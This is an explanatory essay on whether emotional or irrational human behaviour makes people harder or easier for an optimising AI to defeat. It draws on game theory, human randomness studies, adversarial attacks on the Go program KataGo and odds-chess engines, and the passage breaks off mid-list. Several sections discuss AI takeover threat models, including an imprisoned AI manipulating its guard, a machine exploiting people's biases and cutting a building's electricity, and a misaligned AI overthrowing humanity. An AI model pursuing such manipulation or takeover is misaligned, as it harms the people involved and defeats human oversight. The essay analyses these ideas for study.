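# Human irrationality and AI risk: does emotional, non-optimal behaviour make people more or less dangerous to an optimising machine?

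## What human irrationality means, and what is disputed about it

People act out of anger and habit and make mistakes, as well as acting on calculation. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about what this would mean if an advanced AI system came into conflict with humanity. Some expect human irrationality to frustrate such a system, some expect the system to exploit it, and others doubt that it would matter much against an opponent far more capable than any person. The question is hard partly because "irrational" covers several kinds of behaviour and "dangerous" covers several kinds of harm. Decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, provide terms for distinguishing them.

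### Optimising, payoffs and games

An optimising machine ("the machine" for short) is an AI system that chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best. The usual way to make this exact is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option P, the agent multiplies the utility u of each possible outcome x by its probability p, and adds up the results:

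V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. For someone who cares only about money and values every euro equally, the gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the value falls to zero, so this person prefers the original gamble.

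In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising a sum of this form. The agent must be able to rank any two options, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. No option may be infinitely better than another. And if the agent prefers one option to another, giving both the same chance of being replaced by the same third option must not reverse the preference. None of these conditions restricts what the agent wants, so it can maximise expected utility in pursuit of wealth, revenge or a large stamp collection.

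Neither people nor machines can optimise perfectly. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial settings. They propose a more modest standard, bounded optimality, which an agent meets if it does as well as its computing resources allow. The machine in this debate is therefore a very good but imperfect optimiser.

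When several agents interact, a player's payoff is the value to that player of how the game ends. In chess, it might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do, such as playing paper against rock. In an equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to everyone else's. For example, if all drivers keep right, no driver gains by keeping left.

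Chess is also a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Most dealings are not zero-sum. For example, a buyer and a seller who agree on the price of a used car both benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game that is not zero-sum, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

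Limits on calculation can change this result. Russell and Subramanian note that if the game is repeated for a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium strategy for players with unlimited powers of reasoning. But if the players are simple enough automata, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found something similar in a tournament of strategies in the early 1980s. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Even a perfect maximiser has to play tit-for-tat, or something very close to it, against an opponent who will only play tit-for-tat. A player with a crude, fixed rule can therefore change the best strategy for a much cleverer player.

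### Bounded rationality and the quarrel over mistakes

From here on, irrationality means behaviour that serves a person's own goals worse than another available action would, given what the person knows. This standard is less demanding than the one economists have often used. Their "economic man" had clear and extensive knowledge of his situation, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which action would best satisfy them. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

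Simon's alternative became known as bounded rationality, which means making decisions within limits of time, information and computing power, often by rules of thumb. One such rule, which he called satisficing, is to take the first option that is good enough. Someone who is selling a house and receives offers one at a time might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. A rule of this kind can save a lot of effort in chess. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he searched only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of the two positions he tried.

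From the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman emphasised where rules of thumb go wrong. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue. Most people put the probability that the witness is right at about 80%. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 Blue (80% of the 15 Blue cabs) and wrongly call 17 Blue (20% of the 85 Green cabs), so the probability is 12 in 29, or about 41%. People appear to rely on the witness and overlook how rare Blue cabs are.

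The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, objects that researchers in this tradition turned "bounded rationality" into a name for irrationality, the opposite of what Simon meant. When nobody can list the possible outcomes or finish the calculation, there is no optimum to compute, and a simple rule may be the best use of limited resources. His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person considers clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable (such as whether a city has a team in the top football league), and decides by the first clue that distinguishes them. In tests on new cases, the rule often beat linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. Its advantage was greatest when there were few past examples to learn from, because a more flexible method then tends to fit accidents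 of the sample. The essay *Inquiry under bounds* goes further, holding that in many circumstances rationality requires people to use such rules.

The reply has weak points. Someone has to discover and rank the clues before take-the-best can run, and the tally of effort saved leaves out this work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later comparisons also found that ordinary machine-learning methods did just as well. The two camps agree that rules of thumb push judgements in particular directions, but disagree about whether this is a mistake. Gigerenzer says it depends on the environment. That is a problem in a contest, because an intelligent opponent can alter the environment to make a clue misleading. The football clue works because nobody founds football clubs for that purpose.

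### Emotion is a different matter

"Emotional" describes how someone comes to act, while "irrational", in the sense above, describes how badly the action serves that person's goals. An action is often one but not the other. A pedestrian who leaps back from a speeding car out of fright has done the right thing, while the people who answered 80% to the cab problem presumably made their error calmly.

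The ultimatum game is a harder case. One player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses; after a refusal, neither gets anything. People often turn down offers of 30% or less, even when both players are anonymous and cannot gain from a reputation for toughness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such refusals as a simple rule applied where it does not fit, since any offer beats nothing. That description is fair if the person wants only money, but refusing may serve the goals of someone who would also give up some money to avoid rewarding an insult. The choice alone does not show which description is right, and much of the argument about angry or spiteful behaviour depends on this ambiguity.

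### Four things the word covers

Noise is random variation in choices. A cook who salts the same soup by hand every week adds a little more some weeks and a little less in others. Noise is harmful when it leads someone to choose a worse option, but randomness can also be deliberate. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) gives the example of some AI systems that try actions at random while they learn which ones work well, which looks irrational but is not.

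A systematic bias is a mistake that people repeatedly make in the same direction, as when a commuter always allows twenty minutes for a thirty-minute journey. An observer can learn to expect the direction of a biased error, whereas noise produces errors in all directions. Tversky and Kahneman produced a well-known case with a choice between two health programmes. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% of respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When they described the same programmes in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

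People can rationally pursue extreme preferences, which are goals far from the usual. A mountaineer who knows the death rate on a peak and climbs it anyway has not miscalculated. Outsiders easily misread such people. Gigerenzer retells a story from the philosopher John Searle, who went to the Pentagon during the Vietnam War to argue against the bombing of the North. His friend, an official with a doctorate in mathematical economics, drew two curves on a blackboard, one for the benefit of resisting and one for the pain of being bombed. He explained that "they have to give up" where the curves crossed, provided the enemy was rational. The North Vietnamese fought on until American forces withdrew in 1973. One explanation is that the official was right about the enemy's reasoning but badly misjudged its preferences. The curves may have crossed at a level of bombing far beyond any he had in mind.

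Acting without regard to consequences is different from accepting a risk. A driver who has just been cut off may speed after the other car without thinking about a crash, whereas the mountaineer has weighed the danger and accepted it. In principle, the two respond differently to a change in the stakes. A bad enough weather forecast will keep the mountaineer at home, but a higher speeding fine will not deter a driver who is not thinking about fines.

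### Three senses of "dangerous to the machine"

People are harder to defeat if their behaviour lowers the machine's chance of achieving its goal. Even if the machine eventually succeeds, they can make it use more time or resources, or suffer more damage. They are more likely to start or provoke a conflict if their behaviour leads to fighting where a settlement was possible, or gives the machine a reason to strike first. Political scientists have long asked similar questions about leaders who seem mad.

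In a strictly zero-sum game, harming the machine and defeating it are much the same, since whatever it loses its opponents gain. In other games the difference is large. If the responder in an ultimatum game over €100 refuses an offer of €20, the proposer loses €80 and the responder loses €20, and it would be odd to call the responder the winner. A proposer who expects the refusal has reason to offer more, while one who doesn't may make the low offer and leave both worse off. The same disposition to refuse can therefore improve a person's terms or lead to a damaging conflict, depending on what the other side knows.

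### Three positions

Those who think irrationality protects people usually argue that it makes them unpredictable. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson draw on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, as they do in weather forecasts, which become useless after about ten days. Individual neurons can also behave chaotically. If that chaos carries through to behaviour, even a superintelligence, a system with arbitrarily great cognitive ability, could not foresee how a person would respond in some circumstances. This would make precise, long-term manipulation harder, though Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far chaos in the brain affects what people do. Adam Elkus, in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), similarly treats human unreason as an obstacle to a scheming machine. One reader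 of Heninger and Johnson objected that control does not always require prediction, since people cannot forecast the weather far ahead but have found ways to handle whatever weather comes.

The opposing view is that irrationality makes people easier to manipulate. Another reader of the same essay called humans "very hackable" and said that plenty of people manipulate others without superhuman intelligence. Systematic bias is better evidence for this view. If a change of wording can reverse a majority's choice, a machine that has learned which wording moves which people has a powerful way to influence them. Governments already try something similar with "nudges", which arrange people's options to steer their choices. How well such methods work depends on how reliable the biases are, and Gigerenzer points out that some famous effects are not reliable at all. For instance, other researchers could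 not reproduce the finding that people walk more slowly after sorting words associated with old age.

On the remaining view, human irrationality matters little once the gap in ability is large. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity could not win a fight with a superintelligence. In an earlier essay, *Expected creative surprises*, Yudkowsky observed that a weak chess player cannot predict the moves of the former world champion Garry Kasparov but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. The stronger player does not have to be perfect. The chess program Stockfish misjudges some positions that humans understand, as *Generalisation isn't actually that important* notes, but its rating of about 3700 is more than 800 points above the human record.

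Chess may not be a good guide. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open questions including whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Chess is also zero-sum and has fixed rules, so it is mainly relevant to whether people would be harder to defeat. Stockfish's opponents can't make its victory less worthwhile.

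## Random and unfamiliar behaviour in a direct contest

In a zero-sum game, a machine can be safe from an opponent it does not understand. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 with the minimax theorem, which covers zero-sum games with two players and a finite list of strategies for each. Every such game has a value, v. The machine has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever its opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that holds the machine to v. These may have to be mixed strategies, in which a player picks each move at random with set probabilities. If p is the machine's mixed strategy, q is the opponent's and U(p, q) is the machine's expected payoff, then

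max over p of [min over q of U(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of U(p, q)] = v

On the left side of the equation, the opponent knows p and picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the machine knows q and picks its best reply. Because the two sides are equal, a machine playing its best mixed strategy could announce its probabilities in advance without doing any worse, provided it kept each random draw secret.

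### Matching pennies

The simplest example is matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The machine wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the machine plays heads with probability p and the person plays heads with probability q, the machine's expected gain per round is

U = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

At p = ½ the first bracket is zero, so the machine breaks even against any opponent, whether that person reasons carefully, is furious, or puts the coins down without looking. The value of the game is 0.

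Now suppose the person plays heads 60% of the time. A machine that always plays heads wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. Against a 50/50 player, it would gain nothing on average. But a person who notices that the machine always plays heads can switch to tails and win every round.

A person who fears being predicted can do no better here than toss the coin. This holds the machine's expected payoff to zero but cannot push it lower, because a machine that also plays 50/50 has an expected payoff of zero whatever the person does.

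Erratic play is unusually safe in matching pennies, because heads and tails are equally good against a 50/50 machine. In most games, many of the available moves are bad. A chess player who chose moves at random would be very hard to predict, but the machine would beat them easily without adjusting its play.

The theorem has limits. The value of a game can be a loss for the stronger player if that player starts far enough behind, as may happen in odds chess, where one side gives up a piece before the first move. The theorem also does not apply to games that are not zero-sum, where a person may accept a loss to hurt the machine. And it shows only that a safe strategy exists. Finding that strategy is feasible for matching pennies but not for Go, a board game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

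### Exploiting mistakes safely

Exploitation means departing from the safest strategy to profit from an opponent's particular mistakes. It usually involves some risk, as the example of always playing heads shows. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing oneself at least the value of the game on average.

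Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out in 2015 when a machine can exploit an opponent in a repeated game without risking a worse average result than its safe strategy guarantees. The opponent must make "gifts", which are moves that lose something even against the safe strategy. The machine can then risk what it has gained from them. Suppose that in matching pennies the person may also skip a round by giving the machine half a point. A sensible person would never do so. If this person does, the machine is 0.5 ahead and can play heads 75% of the time in the next round. The most it can then lose on average is 0.5, which would bring it back to zero. If the person plays heads 60% of the time, the machine gains another 0.1 on average.

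In ordinary matching pennies, a machine that plays safely gains nothing from a person's mistakes. It can profit from a person's preference for heads only by betting on it, and any such bet could go wrong if the person is only pretending. The machine therefore has to choose between certain safety and a likely profit.

According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), a player who gives up a small part of the gain from an opponent's mistakes can sometimes become much harder to exploit. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) tested several strategies tuned closely to an error-prone opponent in randomly generated zero-sum games, and found that a perfectly rational player could heavily exploit one of the standard ones. A person who could fake a weakness convincingly might therefore trap a machine that tries to exploit it fully.

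To fake one, a person has to notice how the machine has responded and reply in time. People seem to be poor at this. In rock-paper-scissors experiments that *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) tries to explain, people failed to adapt to computer opponents whose moves followed complex patterns, although finding the pattern was the only way to do better than chance.

### How random people are

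Psychologists broadly agree that people are bad at making up random choices. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, summarise the consensus that systematic patterns make people's decisions predictable. The best-known pattern is switching too often. A fair coin gives a different result from the previous toss half the time, but *The role of the working memory storage component* cites experiments in which people judged sequences that switched 60–70% of the time to be more random than those that switched half the time.

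The largest collection of such choices comes from a physics experiment. On 30 November 2016, laboratories on five continents used human volunteers' choices as unpredictable settings for tests of quantum mechanics. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 100,000 people entered more than 97 million zeros and ones in an online game. A learning program tried to guess each entry, and players scored better when it failed. Even so, they chose zero 52% of the time and switched from their previous digit 64% of the time. In matching pennies, a machine that always bet on a switch would have gained about 0.28 a round from those entries, more than from the 60% heads player above.

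People can produce less predictable sequences when they take more care. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) asked online workers to imitate eight tosses of a coin and paid them only if a computer could not confidently identify the results as human. Excluding people who kept repeating the same string left 21,975 strings. The paper then tested how well the eighth toss could be predicted from the first seven. Error was the average squared gap between the predicted probability of heads and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails), so always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. The best method, a table of what had followed each opening sequence in other strings, reduced this only to 0.2441.

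That improvement corresponds to typical predictions of about 58% or 42% instead of 50%, which would win at most about 0.15 a round in matching pennies. The table pooled everyone's answers, so a program that learned one person's habits might have done better. The table also did much better than the two psychological models of excessive switching that the paper tried, which achieved at most 14% of the possible improvement. Most of the usable pattern therefore lay in habits that neither model described.

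Programs that play against one person at a time learn that person's habits. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes a very simple one for rock-paper-scissors. It keeps count of how often the player sticks with the same move (rock after rock, say), changes to the one that would have beaten it (paper after rock), or changes to the one it would have beaten (scissors after rock). It then plays the move that will win if the player does the most common of these again.

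Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, combined several predictors, each based on a different number of past moves. In each round, their program used whichever predictor had done best in the last few rounds, so it could adapt when a player changed habits. It played 300 rounds against each of 52 students, who earned money for winning and drawing, and finished ahead of more than 95% of them. It won 198 rounds and lost 47 against one student, but that result was exceptional. In the eleven matches for which the paper gives detailed scores, the program averaged only about 36 more wins than losses, or 0.12 per round.

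An edge of this size makes human habits a modest weakness in a single encounter but a serious one when a machine can meet people repeatedly. Against the person who plays heads 60% of the time, the machine still loses two rounds in five, but after 300 rounds the probability that it is ahead is above 99.9%.

In at least one game, frustration seems to make people's play more predictable, which would hinder anyone hoping to confuse a machine. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, had 31 people play 225 rounds against a computer that chose at random. Players tended to switch moves after a loss or a draw, and after a draw they tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their last one. After a win they showed no clear preference. Dyson and colleagues attribute the difference to small emotional reactions to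 bad results, though they did not measure emotion and some of the effects were small. These habits did not hurt the players, who won 34% of rounds and lost 33%, because the computer's random play could not exploit them. A program that kept track of results could have done so.

### Unfamiliar moves

Unfamiliar behaviour is different from random behaviour. A move is unfamiliar to a machine if nothing in its training prepared it for the situation the move creates. Such a move can be completely predictable and still succeed if the machine misjudges how to respond. This can happen whenever the machine relies on learned judgement because it cannot work out the perfect strategy.

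The best evidence comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The strongest publicly available Go program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. It needs only a few dozen search steps per move to play better than any human.

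In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It first learned to exploit the way a game ends, which is when both players pass. KataGo would pass when it rated its position as far ahead, although stray enemy stones inside its territory meant the territory did not count under the computer scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

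The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, and the attacker found a deeper weakness. It builds a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround the group with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate falls too late to save the ring, often just one move before the whole ring is captured. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo plays far above the best human level, but it lost 97% of 1,000 games to this attack. With 10 million steps it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

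The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because its strange play leads to positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

People could learn the method too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players later used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

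At first sight, this looks like human craziness beating machine logic, and some people have described it that way. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that players can now beat top programs by playing dumb. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) and added that AI can deal only with normal people and cannot cope when someone suddenly starts acting crazy.

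The experiments do not support this lesson. Wang and colleagues also tried several crude attacks, including playing random legal moves, playing random moves around the edge of the board, and mirroring KataGo's moves. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to the random and edge attacks, mostly because of the passing trick. But none of the crude attacks worked well against the strongest version once it looked ahead as few as four steps per move.

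The ring attack takes planning. A player has to build the inner group, lead the program to complete the ring, close in from outside before the program reacts, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Anger or carelessness seems unlikely to produce that sequence. People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before a computer search found them. Ke Jie gives a similar account, in which researchers set a very weak program against strong ones and people copied what worked.

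An earlier public trial also suggests that people playing in their ordinary, varied ways rarely find such weaknesses. In April 2019 OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. More than 3,000 teams played over 7,000 games. The program won 99.4% of the games, and only 29 teams beat it.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

Once designers know about a weakness, they can try to remove it. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved versions. One beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 search steps. At 65,536 steps, the same attacker's win rate fell to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*,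 the researchers' own summary. But after the developer also trained KataGo on examples of the newer attacks, another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps. By then, a different attacker had found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, in which they trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version was largely resistant to every attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training budget, beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps, again with a ring. The new rings looked only slightly different to a human and were no harder to deal with, but KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings rather than the pattern they shared.

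The researchers thought the type of neural network might cause the weakness, so they built a Go program with a different type. It had the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs that ring attacks can beat. The remaining possible cause is training by self-play, since a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

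The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Ke Jie's livestream remarks from August 2026 suggest that the weakness persists, but they are much weaker evidence than a controlled test. People can also now beat KataGo with conventional rather than erratic play if they have a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games with an advantage of two stones, worth about 17 points. He lost the first badly. In the second, he opened with a long standard sequence that left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by 4.5 points through steady play and exact calculation, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won the third by 11.5 points, according to the Korean reporter 강 (*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

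The Go results suggest that even a machine far above human level may have simple weaknesses, but it is unclear how much this would help people in a real conflict. The attackers practised on a fixed copy of KataGo, could lose as often as they needed to, and then played an opponent that did not learn from its defeats. A hostile machine might not allow any of this. People might still be able to practise on a similar system, because the expert's method worked on programs other than KataGo. The attacking program itself transferred much less well, winning only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 4% against a third, ELF OpenGo.

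### The argument from chaos

Simple mathematics shows how tightly chaos in the brain, the subject of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, could limit a machine's forecasts. In a chaotic system, a small initial uncertainty ε₀ grows roughly as

ε(t) = ε₀e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast errors multiply. A forecast becomes useless when the uncertainty reaches some size L, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(L/ε₀)

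Because of the logarithm, reducing the initial uncertainty a thousandfold extends the forecast by only about 6.9/λ. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts 1/λ for chaos in neurons at typically less than a second. At that value, measuring someone's brain a thousand times more precisely would add less than seven seconds to a forecast of its chaotic activity. Even the best possible copy of the brain would soon diverge from the original.

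This would rule out some frightening scenarios. In one, described by AI Impacts, an imprisoned AI says something to its guard that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance. It would also be impossible to manipulate someone by simulating their whole brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that works. It is unclear how much protection this gives in practice, since AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not compared its argument with the record of human brainwashing.

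A machine can often get around this limit by working from averages. Nobody can say what the weather will be on a particular day next July, but it is safe to plan on July being warmer than January. In the same way, a program playing matching pennies can exploit a tendency without certainty about the next round. The 64% rate of switching in the physics experiment was one such tendency, and it was visible despite any chaos in 100,000 brains. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves can shift unpredictably. Shifting averages are a better defence, but the rock-paper-scissors program that kept checking which predictor had worked lately could cope with a good deal of shifting.

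A machine can also steer towards situations where prediction is easier. In pinball, tiny differences in the ball's path grow with every bounce, and after a few bounces nobody can say where it will go. A skilled player keeps the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table and reacts quickly when it comes back. A machine might likewise prefer plans that work whatever people's moods or responses, such as cutting off a building's electricity.

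Finally, a machine can adjust its actions as events unfold. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, by seeding clouds for instance, but that controlling it would require new adjustments every day as uncertainty builds up. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that chaos helps a controller, because very small pushes can steer a chaotic system. Another replied that this works only while the machine has access, since its influence fades once it loses contact, and that other people who are watching closely can undo small pushes as they happen. The second reader suggested that a weakly superhuman system might need to keep intervening to hold a person under its influence, in which case a retreat to the countryside could be enough to free them from it.

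None of this affects the minimax theorem, which requires no forecast of the opponent. Even AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that chaos would allow people helped by narrow AI tools to compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Chaos in the brain mainly hinders long plans that depend on exactly how a particular person will react. It hinders a machine much less if the machine can watch what people do and respond.

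## How a machine can exploit predictable human mistakes

A machine can exploit people's mistakes without predicting exactly what anyone will do, as long as it has a rough estimate of which mistakes are likely. The best evidence comes from odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, to play people with this handicap. A side that starts without a knight, a rook or its queen should lose to perfect play, so Leela can win or draw only if its opponent makes mistakes.

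Ratings make it possible to compare results against different opponents. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. To become a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, a player has to reach a rating of 2500.

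### Why ordinary engines play badly from behind

The 2023 essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an amateur's games against the chess program Stockfish. The amateur was rated about 1100, which implied roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning an ordinary game. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, the amateur needed about 50 games to win one.

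The amateur avoided risks and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. With the extra queen, the amateur started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with.

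Stockfish did little to prevent this because it looks for moves that hold up against the strongest replies, and in a lost position none do. Cohen, in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, notes that a chess position has only three objective values: win, draw and loss. If every move loses against perfect play, an engine that could calculate to the end of the game would have no basis for ranking them. Real engines can't calculate that far, so they rank moves by their prospects against an equally superhuman opponent.

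In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on Leela's odds versions, discussed a position where one move gave up a rook and another allowed a brilliant checkmate. He preferred to allow the checkmate because even a grandmaster might overlook it, while giving up the rook was like resigning. If the opponent would find the checkmate 70% of the time and the game would otherwise be level, the expected score from allowing it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, against perhaps 0.01 after losing the rook.

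Such gambles carry little risk for a player who is already losing. A failed trap can turn a draw into a loss in a level position, but a player in a lost position gives up nothing by setting one, because even the safest strategy can't guarantee a draw.

### Contempt settings and specialised networks

Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from any position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting called contempt, which adjusts these estimates for the difference in rating between the players. A bad position then counts as less bad if the opponent is weaker and still has many chances to make a mistake. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced the first public version for knight odds, which assumed a rating of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the person.

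The setting gave Leela a distinctive style. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, observed that Leela often gave up pawns on top of the missing knight to keep the position tense, and used its remaining pawns to shut in the opponent's pieces. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes Leela retreating to avoid an exchange, even though this objectively weakened its position, and choosing strange pawn structures that few people have ever played.

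Contempt could not correct the network's poor evaluation of unfamiliar positions, a weakness similar to the one that ring attacks exposed in KataGo. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network played worse as the developers removed more pieces, and it had particular trouble with missing bishops. It evaluated positions as if the bishops were still on the board, and so neglected the pawns they would have protected.

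The developers next trained networks for odds chess. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training an existing network further on games between Leela, a knight down, and an engine that imitated strong human players. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, says each network was trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The imitating engines included versions of Maia, a program trained on records of human games to play the moves people would choose. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, says in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns how to play with a piece missing as one colour and how people play as the other, which lets the search look for moves that people are likely to miss.

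Two matches at knight odds give a rough idea of the improvement. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against the version that used contempt alone. In December 2024 Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a specialised network. The matches don't show why the new network was better. Its training could have improved its judgement of unfamiliar positions, its predictions of human mistakes, or both.

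### Search-contempt

Beyond a certain point, though, giving Leela more time to search made it play worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains why and describes a remedy.

Leela explores possible continuations by repeating a short procedure many times. It starts from the current position, follows one line of moves, and adds a new position, or node, at the end of the line. The network evaluates that node, and Leela updates the average result of every move along the line. At each position s on the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

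Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the move's average result so far for the player whose turn it is, and P is the network's initial estimate of how promising the move is. N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen any move at the position, N(s,a) is the number of times it has chosen this one, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula steers the search towards moves it has rarely tried. As the counts grow, Q matters more, and the search spends nearly all its time on the best move.

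Ordinary search applies this rule to both players. The longer it runs, the better the opponent's expected replies become, until Leela is once more planning against a superhuman opponent. Search-contempt prevents this as follows:

1. At Leela's own positions, the search uses the ordinary rule throughout.
2. At each of the opponent's positions, it uses the ordinary rule for the first L visits, where L is a limit that the developers choose.
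3. It then records how many of those visits went to each reply, n(a), and freezes these numbers.
4. On every later visit it picks the opponent's reply at random, giving each reply the probability n(a)/L.

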